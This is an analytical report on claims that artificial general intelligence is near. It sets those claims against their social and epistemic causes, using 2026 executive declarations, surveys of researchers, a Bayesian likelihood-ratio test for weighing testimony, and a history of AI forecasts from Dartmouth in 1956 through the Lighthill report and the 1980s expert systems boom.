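# Claims that strong AI is near: technical evidence and social causes

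## The question, the terms and a test

Predictions that machines will soon match human intelligence are as old as the field of artificial intelligence (AI), which dates from a summer workshop in 1956. They have come in waves, which have tended to coincide with surges in funding. In September 2026 some prominent people said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. The term means, roughly, a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, closed a briefing on its new model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

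Such a statement has two possible explanations. The speaker may be reporting real improvements in machines that people close to the work can see. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Or the statement may owe more to the speaker's situation than to the machine. Nvidia sells the processors on which OpenAI trained Astra, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was Huang's second such declaration in a year. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues more generally that AGI is a vague term and that the definitions in circulation mostly suit the economic interests of the people who offer them.

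The better explanation may well vary by decade and by speaker. Finding out requires agreed terms and a way to tell the explanations apart.

### The terms

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term *strong AI* in 1980 for a thesis he rejected, that a computer running the right program would thereby have a mind. Later writers used the term loosely for any machine with general human-level ability, and most forecasts that give a date are about such ability. A machine could do every job in an office without having a mind. A test score is relevant to the thesis Searle rejected only for someone who already accepts that ability is enough for a mind.

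*AGI* belongs to the ability side. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a small group of researchers adopted the term in the 1990s, during one of the "AI winters" when the field lost funding and reputation. Business leaders took it up much later, and by then it had no single meaning. OpenAI's charter, as Business Standard reports, defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives an AI system the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists use on people and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100%, where 100%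 is AGI. Huang set a far lower standard in an interview earlier in 2026, recounted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. An AI agent could meet it by building a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero, so AGI by his standard could exist while every large company still needed its staff.

Some of this looseness may be impossible to remove. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ enormously and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks, how to weight them, or what limits to set on time and tools. This seems right as an argument against a sharp line, but it matters less at the extremes. If a machine did better than nearly everyone at nearly everything, or worse, any sensible weighting would lead to the same conclusion. The problem arises in between,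 when a machine beats specialists at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do.

For their questionnaires, survey researchers settled on the term *HLMI*, which stands for high-level (some writers say human-level) machine intelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a much stricter definition, in which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

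A date for human-level AI means little without the exact question that produced it. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Those who were asked about HLMI gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance of it by 2047. Others were asked about the "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their 50% date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though tasks and occupations are nearly the same thing. The occupation group had also first thought about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the HLMI group was told to assume no major disruption to science. Grace and colleagues do not know which difference caused the gap.

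A *claim of imminence* is a statement that strong AI or AGI already exists or will exist within about ten years. Since 2012, most such claims have been about *data-driven AI*, meaning systems that learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by programmers. The main kind is the deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the connections between these units to improve the network's outputs. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, are deep neural networks that learn by predicting the next word of a text. Improving such systems has depended heavily on more data and more processors, which cost money, so predictions about the technology easily become part of the case for funding it.

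*Hype* means promises about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them and attract attention, money or support. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype more strictly, as any claim about performance or capability that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. Both definitions depend on the evidence available when the claim is made, so a promise can be hype and still come true. A *bubble* is a rise in investment and prices beyond what later earnings justify. The technology behind a bubble can still work, as British railways did after their shares collapsed in the 1840s.

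Two kinds of condition might produce a claim without good evidence. *Social conditions* are the funding, competition, careers, media and politics that reward some claims over others. Thais describes one mechanism, the "novelty trap", in which funders who expect quick returns give researchers a reason to exaggerate the speed and originality of their work and to play down doubts about reliability. Contracts can matter as well. AGI was once a trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that it no longer was, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

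*Epistemic conditions* concern how well people are placed to know the answer: whether they have clear definitions, good measurements and feedback on past errors, and who gets asked. They can be poor even when everybody is honest. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away. Respondents asked for the probability for a given year put it, in effect, 34 years away. Nobody had a motive to mislead, but people don't have a settled forecast in mind, so the form of the question influences their answer.

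### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI is about to change everything is usually making three claims that need different evidence: that capability is rising fast, that general intelligence is near, and that society will soon be transformed.

Repeated scores on a fixed set of tests can settle whether capability is rising fast, at least for the skills those tests cover. The OSWorld figures are evidence of this kind.

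Judging whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near requires a definition of it as well as an estimate of how fast AI is improving. Musser usefully distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them almost anything. Because of that generality, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived years ago with language models. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks today's systems still do not qualify, because a truly intelligent machine would not need the whole internet to learn. They are judging the same systems by different criteria, so another year of rising test scores would not obviously resolve their disagreement.

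Social transformation depends on what people do with the machines. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay prompted by an earlier OpenAI model called o3, argues that reaching even an agreed threshold of capability would change little immediately. Businesses would still need many complementary inventions before they could use the new systems productively, and the pace of that work depends on how fast institutions change. This is a strong argument about the economy, but it does not support the essay's further conclusion that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for safety. A system that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous from the moment someone runs it, however slowly the economy adapts. A technology can also transform society without being intelligent, as electricity did.

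*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes transformationalists, who hold that continued AI development will change society profoundly, from sceptics, who doubt that AI can or will do so. Both views have a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but argues that successive technologies together produce one unending exponential. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think the change is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts, but with different curves. Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of an S-curve for an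 exponential. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the disagreement is fundamentally philosophical. They say it depends on whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how anyone would recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will outrun the bottlenecks that slow it. They think none of these questions can be settled by scientific proof. Their argument is persuasive for forecasts that run to the end of the century or, in Kurzweil's case, until intelligence saturates the universe. It is less persuasive for claims that AGI is near or already here. A ten-year forecast can be checked after ten years, and a claim that AGI already exists can be compared now with the speaker's own definition. Even the question about bottlenecks is partly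 a matter of measurement, since Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

Their division into two parties also combines beliefs that are better kept separate. They describe transformationalists as people who think that AGI may come soon and that its arrival will remake society, but someone who accepted the argument about slow adoption could believe the first without the second.

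### Would the speaker have said it anyway?

A claim *tracks the evidence* if the speaker would probably not have made it, or would have changed it, had the evidence been different. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, turns this into a number. Let T stand for "AGI is near" and C for the event that a certain person says so. Then:

odds of T after hearing C = odds of T before × P(C if T is true) / P(C if T is false)

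The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. If it equals 1, the speaker was equally likely to say the same thing whether or not T is true, so the listener has learned nothing about T.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A listener initially gives T a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The head of a company that is raising capital then says that AGI is near. Suppose such a person would say so with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.80 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The odds rise to about 0.30 and the probability to about 23%, an increase of about three percentage points, even if the statement made headlines around the world.

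Now suppose that a long-standing sceptic changes sides. This person is stubborn, so the probability of their coming round is only 0.30 if AGI is near, and 0.05 if it is not. The ratio is 6, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5 and the probability from 20% to 60%. The statement carries weight because the sceptic would rarely make it in error.

The same invented numbers also fix how much a listener should make of each person *not* saying that AGI is near:

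| Speaker | What happens | If T is true | If T is false | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | Says AGI is near | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |
| Company leader | Does not say so | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Sceptic | Changes sides | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 60% |
| Sceptic | Keeps denying it | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 16% |

So events are informative when they go against a speaker's habit or interest. If ten company leaders made the claim independently, their likelihood ratios would multiply and raise the 20% to 58%. But they court many of the same investors and respond to one another's announcements, so the true figure is probably much closer to what one leader's claim would justify.

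A likelihood ratio can be close to 1 for two reasons. Social conditions usually have this effect by making people pay too little attention to the evidence, like the company leader in the example. Epistemic conditions can have the same effect on an honest, attentive researcher, because the evidence itself is poor. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the available tests look encouraging with probability 0.60 if AGI is near and 0.50 if it is not, and that the researcher reports them faithfully. The ratio is 1.2, so an encouraging report raises the probability that AGI is near from 20% to only 23%, the same as the company leader's claim did.

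Nobody can observe what a speaker would have said given different evidence, so one has to estimate it from what is on record. The most direct guide is what the same person said when the evidence was different. Huang had already declared AGI achieved months before Astra came out, so his September statement can hardly have depended on Astra alone, whereas Brockman had earlier in the year put himself at "70 to 80% there". It also helps to look at people with similar interests. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term" days before the launch, so the company's interest did not lead everybody in it to say the same thing. The best guide is a speaker who has said in advance what would change his or her mind. These guides are rough and will seldom support a precise figure, but they are often good enough to tell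 a ratio near 1 from a ratio near 6.

### What the test cannot settle

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. A chip seller who says that AGI has arrived has an obvious motive, but the claim may still be true. The interested executive's statement raised the probability from 20% to 23%. It would have lowered the probability only if executives were *more* likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. A motive is a reason to give the testimony little weight and to examine the AI systems themselves.

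The test's other limit is that both explanations can be true at once. A leader may have excellent evidence and also a financial reason to speak, either of which would be enough to prompt the claim. Such a claim fails the test because the leader would have made it even without the evidence, but it may still be well supported. The causes can also reinforce each other. Fisher and Severini note that belief in coming AGI creates pressure to get there first, and the resulting effort may produce some of the progress that people had predicted. Showing that money motivated a claim therefore doesn't rule out technical progress as another cause.

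### Denials

People who say that strong AI is far off have interests and habits too. In the 1990s the field discouraged optimism. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term AGI, told Musser that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was thought "a nutcase". A young researcher therefore had good reason to sound doubtful whatever the evidence. Doubt doesn't guarantee better forecasting, either. In 2005 Modis fitted one of his S-curves to internet use and expected adoption to level off at around 72% of the population. Two decades later, Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92% and still rising.

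The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is among the best-known deniers. He says he has heard for a quarter of a century that the missing pieces would come next year with a little more data. A long record of denial has the same weakness as a long record of promises, because if Marcus would have said no in any year, his saying no this year is little evidence. But he also gives reasons. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus name standards that a machine could in principle meet, such as reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions, and say that current systems have not met them. That part of the denial can track the evidence. They also argue that the systems are increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations, and that it is a mistake to confuse approximation with intelligence itself. It is hard to think of any performance that would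 count against this argument, and a denial that no performance could overturn has a likelihood ratio of 1 for claims about ability. Searle's argument deliberately has the same feature, since it was never a forecast about what machines would be able to do.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that the weakening of AGI's definition often went along with growing commercial incentives. That is a reason to check which definition a speaker is using, but rejecting a definition because it suits a company would again be the genetic fallacy, since the definition could still be sensible.

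Judging a claim or denial in this way requires asking four questions. What exactly did the person claim, by what definition and for what date? What evidence existed at the time? How was the speaker rewarded for the claim, and would they have lost anything by claiming the opposite? What happened afterwards? The outcome shows whether the claim was right, but a speaker can read the evidence well and still be wrong, or be right without having looked at any. Whether the speaker was worth listening to depends more on the first three answers, and on what they said once the date had passed.

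## The first predictions, 1956 to 1973

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months in the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, studying what they called "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in one summer.

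This was far too hopeful, but Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 1* (2013), think the confidence was understandable. Some of the organisers had built computers or programming languages, so they knew first-hand what the machines could do. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people had managed before, and nobody had good reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. There was also reason for caution, because the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory, about 9 kilobytes. Anyone who expected machines like that to think had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for thought.

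The proposal gave no date for a machine as intelligent as a person. Alan Turing had already made a dated forecast in 1950, which Armstrong and colleagues summarise as a machine passing his test of conversation by 2000. More famous forecasts followed in 1957, when Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate in economics, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes four of its predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion unless the rules barred it, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Simon also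 predicted, without giving a date, that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future".

Most of the other well-known forecasts came from Simon, Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article in *Fortune*, recorded another forecast by Minsky.

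| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Chess champion, important theorem, valued music, psychology as programs | 1967 |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
| 1962 | Good | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
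| 1964 | Minsky | Computers smarter than people in many ways | 1994 |
| 1965 | Good | A machine far beyond any human intellect, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | The same machine as in 1965 | 1984 to 2004 |

Only the 1957 forecasts had deadlines within ten years, and they were about particular achievements. Most forecasts of general intelligence had deadlines fifteen or more years away, so they were not claims of imminence as this report uses the term. McCarthy may be an exception. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, but Moravec was writing 25 years later, in 1988.

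### Two famous quotations

Writers on the period often quote Simon's 1960 line about "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon goes on to list work in which people would keep an advantage, including some kinds of problem solving, services that depend on face-to-face contact, and jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level machines.

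Even in context, Simon's prediction was wrong. He was applying the economists' principle of *comparative advantage*, by which each party does the work at which it is relatively best, even if one party is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still operate and leave the typing to him. So Simon could consistently expect machines to be capable of all work and people to go on doing some of it. He predicted that machines would be *able* to do every task, which is a weaker claim than the 2023 survey of AI researchers' standard that machines do every task better and more cheaply. But in 1980 machines were nowhere near able to do every task.

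The other quotation is probably not genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. The article quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". That would have been a real claim that strong AI was near. Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later called it "made up". His colleague Bert Raphael said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to one historian it could barely get down a straight corridor.

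Minsky disowned this forecast years before it could have failed, which makes his denial easier to believe than one made after a failure. His later account of his own views is less reliable. He said that around 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing this range before 1981, and it is hard to reconcile with his 1967 forecast of "within a generation".

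### What the programs could do

In his speech, Simon listed his evidence and admitted that examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another designed small electric motors, one played a fair game of checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois had composed music that a judge Simon trusted found interesting. By 1964 general opinion of the music was less favorable, and Burck reported that hearing it repeatedly tended to "induce exasperation". The impressive range of tasks was some evidence of generality, but each program did only one small thing.

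The most impressive early program was Simon's own Logic Theorist, which he produced with Newell and J. C. Shaw in 1956. It found proofs for some of the theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the logical foundations of mathematics. At least one proof was shorter than the one in the book.

Finding a proof means searching through sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with each step. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field that he finished in 1960, worked through an example. If there are ten options at every step, a solution twenty steps long is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences, which is far too many to try. Suppose, though, that the program can first find four intermediate results along the way. It then has five searches of four steps each:

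5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 sequences, instead of 10²⁰

Researchers used the word *heuristics* for rules of thumb that cut down a search in this way. Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to generalize the idea in their next program, the General Problem Solver. It compared the current state with the goal, looked up a method for reducing the difference, applied it, and compared again. To turn "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S", it first swapped the two halves, because S was on the wrong side. It then rewrote "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q", and finally swapped P and Q. Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic, so it was natural to hope that the same program would work on any problem, given the right table of differences and methods.

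McCarthy later blamed that hope for the failed forecasts. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he says that the inventors of this scheme, and of a later one called PLANNER, believed that any problem-solving ability would fit their formalism, and that this belief led to published predictions with dates. He adds that if they had been right about the formalisms, the machines might have met the dates. On his account, the forecasts came from a theory that the inventors sincerely held and had tested only on small problems.

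### Chess and the first step

Chess looked like the ideal place to test such a theory, because the rules are exact, the result is clear, and a program needs no knowledge of the world outside the board. There are roughly 10¹²⁰ lines of play, too many to search exhaustively, so a machine that played well would presumably have to do something like thinking. Many of the first researchers also believed that a few great principles underlay all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these in chess and apply them elsewhere. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whose history Muehlhauser quotes, remark that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and that somebody might have noticed this. McCarthy preferred a Soviet colleague's comparison of chess with *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient. This is a better argument for studying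 chess, but it does not imply that a better chess program is progress towards human intelligence.

Progress was slow even in chess. According to Dr. Dobb's, Newell, Shaw and Simon's 1959 chess program needed more than an hour per move. In 1964, with three years of Simon's decade left, Arthur Samuel of IBM judged that no program played much better than an advanced novice. By 1972 the best programs had reached the level of an English county club player. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted.

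Simon told Burck in 1964 that his forecast was still justified. When a philosopher asked him for the reference in 1998, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). A forecast that stays the same whatever the programs do is little evidence of when they will succeed. Good did revise his forecast. In 1962 he thought his machine was 16 years away, and in 1970 he thought it was about 24 years away.

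A 1982 *Fortune* article, quoted by Muehlhauser, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the general error of assuming that getting a simple program to work puts people on the road to a useful machine with real intelligence. Search problems show why this assumption is so tempting. If there are ten options at each step, a program that can try 100,000 sequences can solve five-step problems. Ten-step problems require 10¹⁰ sequences, or 100,000 times as much work, even though the program seems halfway to solving them. A computer a thousand times faster would add only three steps. The early programs were real successes, but people were wrong to assume that effort and faster machines would be enough for the same methods to produce real intelligence.

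### Who believed the forecasts

Quite a few people in the field doubted that strong AI was near. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which many components shared each function and no single component had a simple job. In 1961 John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, told a panel that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture of the field was almost completely false, and Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Samuel, whose checkers program learned from experience until it regularly beat him, was also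 wary of large claims. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a full-length attack on the field in 1965.

All these people knew roughly the same programs, so the programs alone cannot explain why some expected human-level machines in twenty years and others did not. The optimists had a theory of intelligence that made the early results look like a beginning. They were also the people who published forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early papers give no timetable, and he suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. A later collection of AI forecasts contains only five made before 1971 by the field's first scientists, and the whole generation's reputation for optimism rests largely on three or four outspoken men.

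The first survey dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They had said when they expected computing systems with intelligence at the adult human level:

| Expected wait | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

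The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The largest group expected to wait more than 50 years, whereas Darrach had reported two years earlier that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among researchers. But the survey is poor evidence about opinion in 1960, because several of the early hopes had already failed by 1972.

Researchers sometimes supplied the bolder stories that the press liked. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt announced the perceptron, a machine that adjusted its own connections as it learned to classify images. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the *New York Times* headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Rosenblatt (1958) made a similar claim in his own laboratory's magazine, promising a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". His actual machine was a grid of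 400 light sensors, and six years later its main achievement was an improving ability to recognise letters and numerals.

Minsky made the opposite mistake and underestimated the perceptron. In a 1960 survey, he predicted that simple brain-like networks would "never threaten to compete" in problem-solving power with programs that people had deliberately designed. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple versions of such networks had severe limits, and funding for the approach soon dwindled to almost nothing. The proofs were correct, but his earlier claim that the networks would never compete was a guess, and the deep networks behind today's strongest systems descend from the perceptron.

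It is harder to show that money produced the forecasts. The US Army, Navy and Air Force jointly supported Minsky's work, and he acknowledged them on the first page of his survey. He wrote there that the world was on the threshold of an era that intelligent machines might dominate, but also that existing programs proved theorems "of rather undistinguished character" and only occasionally beat their designers at games. Those admissions were unlikely to impress a sponsor. Patrick Winston of MIT did admit to a financial motive, recalling in 1982 that "in the days when it was difficult to get funding" researchers had found themselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration. If he was right, money inflated the claims most when funding was scarce, and so may have mattered less in the confident early years.

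### The retreat

Machine translation was the first large disappointment. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to the textbook history that Muehlhauser cites. The decision followed the evidence unusually closely for a funding decision. Pierce, who chaired the committee, was openly doubtful, but anyone who knew both languages could see how bad the translations were. In 1963 Shannon, who was friendlier to the field, had also called the results mediocre and said that good translation would need some notion of meaning.

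The British reversal was more complicated. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh was pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion, and he spent two months reading and corresponding to form one. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain and nervous system, but condemned the work in between, which he called "building robots" and which included most attempts at general intelligence.

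His main technical argument was the *combinatorial explosion*, the multiplying of possibilities described above. He said programmers could overcome it only by supplying a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem. Chess programs depended on people to build a formula for judging positions from their own experience, and the machine contributed speed. DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data, succeeded because its designers had studied that one task in detail. General-purpose programs had always been disappointing, and the long-term goal seemed "as remote as ever". Yet respected scientists were still writing to tell him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

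The council published four replies with the report. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the work Lighthill rejected was the basic science of the subject, and that the failure of wild forecasts did not make researchers' achievements any less valuable. He said that everyone in the field had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that nobody could yet tell how far heuristics would overcome it. Michie complained that Lighthill had read the work of the leading American researchers but had not asked their opinions. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh agreed with much of the criticism and thought AI's real value was in making theories of the mind precise. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly sided with Lighthill and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label".

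People on both sides had a stake in the outcome. Sutherland and Michie belonged to the universities with Britain's two main AI groups, and both asked for the American computer. Admissions that went against the speaker's interests are more useful evidence. Sutherland conceded that much British work was about seven years behind the American laboratories. McCarthy wrote in his own review that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but he also called the field only moderately successful and complained of its "look ma, no hands" disease, by which he meant that researchers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining which mechanism had made it work. McCarthy was one of the field's founders and was replying to a hostile report, so he had strong reasons not to say this, which makes it good evidence that the disappointment was real.

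Lighthill's report has weak passages. He speculated that men built robots to compensate for being unable to give birth, and Sutherland answered, correctly, that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of his work. But Lighthill did examine the best evidence against his view, Terry Winograd's program of about 1971, which could discuss a table-top world of toy blocks in ordinary English. He admired the program but didn't change his conclusion. He argued that slow conversation about a few blocks already took all the power of a large computer, and that a wider subject would bring back the combinatorial explosion. A program that could converse about a much wider subject would have refuted him, but none appeared for a long time.

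*Expectations* fell mainly because of the evidence. Results in translation, chess, speech recognition and robotics had all been worse than researchers had hoped, and many of those who lowered their expectations had careers that depended on the field.

Technical failure alone does not explain the fall in funding, which varied between countries that had seen the same programs fail. Britain ended support in all but two universities. In the United States, the Mansfield Amendment required the military research agency to favour work with a defined mission, which made basic research of any kind harder to fund, however well it was going. Yet Nils Nilsson, a historian and early AI researcher, holds that the promise of applications kept total AI funding up through the 1970s, and he dates a boom from about 1975.

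Lighthill wrote that where the military funded research, scientists tended to avoid disagreeing in public in the hope of more total funding, and that a poorer country such as Britain could not afford this. His argument was a reason to choose carefully between projects, but it had no bearing on whether general intelligence was possible or how long it would take.

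## The expert systems boom of the 1980s

Lighthill argued in 1973 that programs succeeded only when people gave them a great deal of knowledge about one narrow problem. The next AI boom came from programs of this kind called *expert systems*, which store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and apply them to new cases. The most famous was R1, later renamed XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers chose from hundreds of components, so almost every order was different, and someone had to check that nothing was missing and work out where each part would go.

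### How R1 worked

In 1981 John McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, translated one of R1's rules into English. Shortened and simplified, it reads:

> IF the current task is putting modules into slots,
> and the next module connects terminals,
> and it has no panel space yet,
> and enough slots of the right type are free,
> THEN check whether there is panel space for it.

R1 held the facts about an order in a working memory. On each cycle it found the rules whose conditions matched those facts, picked one (usually the most specific) and carried it out. This changed the facts, so different rules matched on the next cycle. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, which gives roughly 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁷⁷, possible sequences. R1 hardly had to search them, because its rules were detailed enough to pick a correct path every time.

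Getting the rules was the hard part. McDermott showed R1's output to Digital's experts, asked them what was wrong with it and wrote new rules from their answers. The first version had about 250 rules, and he guessed that this was half of what it needed. Five months later it had about 750, because the special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Digital then tested it on 50 recent orders. R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and 10 of them concerned details that the human configurers didn't normally work out.

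The same design made expert systems brittle. A rule covers only situations that somebody has thought of, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, notes that results became unreliable at or beyond the edge of a system's knowledge. The systems had no common sense and could not learn, so when Digital brought out a new component, somebody had to describe it and often write new rules for it. After seven years R1 had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year, or about 12 per working day. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

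### The money

R1 still saved Digital far more than 59 people would have cost. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. The usual figure is $40 million, although *Communications of the ACM* credits that to R1 and a related system together.

Few other companies had a problem that suited the technology so well. According to a textbook history quoted by Muehlhauser, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which saved it an estimated $10 million a year, or an average of $100,000 per system. The estimates for R1, the most famous expert system, were 250 to 400 times higher, so anyone who judged the market by R1 was going to be disappointed.

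Businesses still invested heavily. By the same account, nearly every major US corporation had its own AI group, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Senator puts investment in 1985 at around $1 billion. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry insider recalls that the expert systems business never became very large but drew undue attention. This is compatible with the figure of billions, because that figure also covered robots, vision systems and specialised computers, and companies spent much of the money on their own staff.

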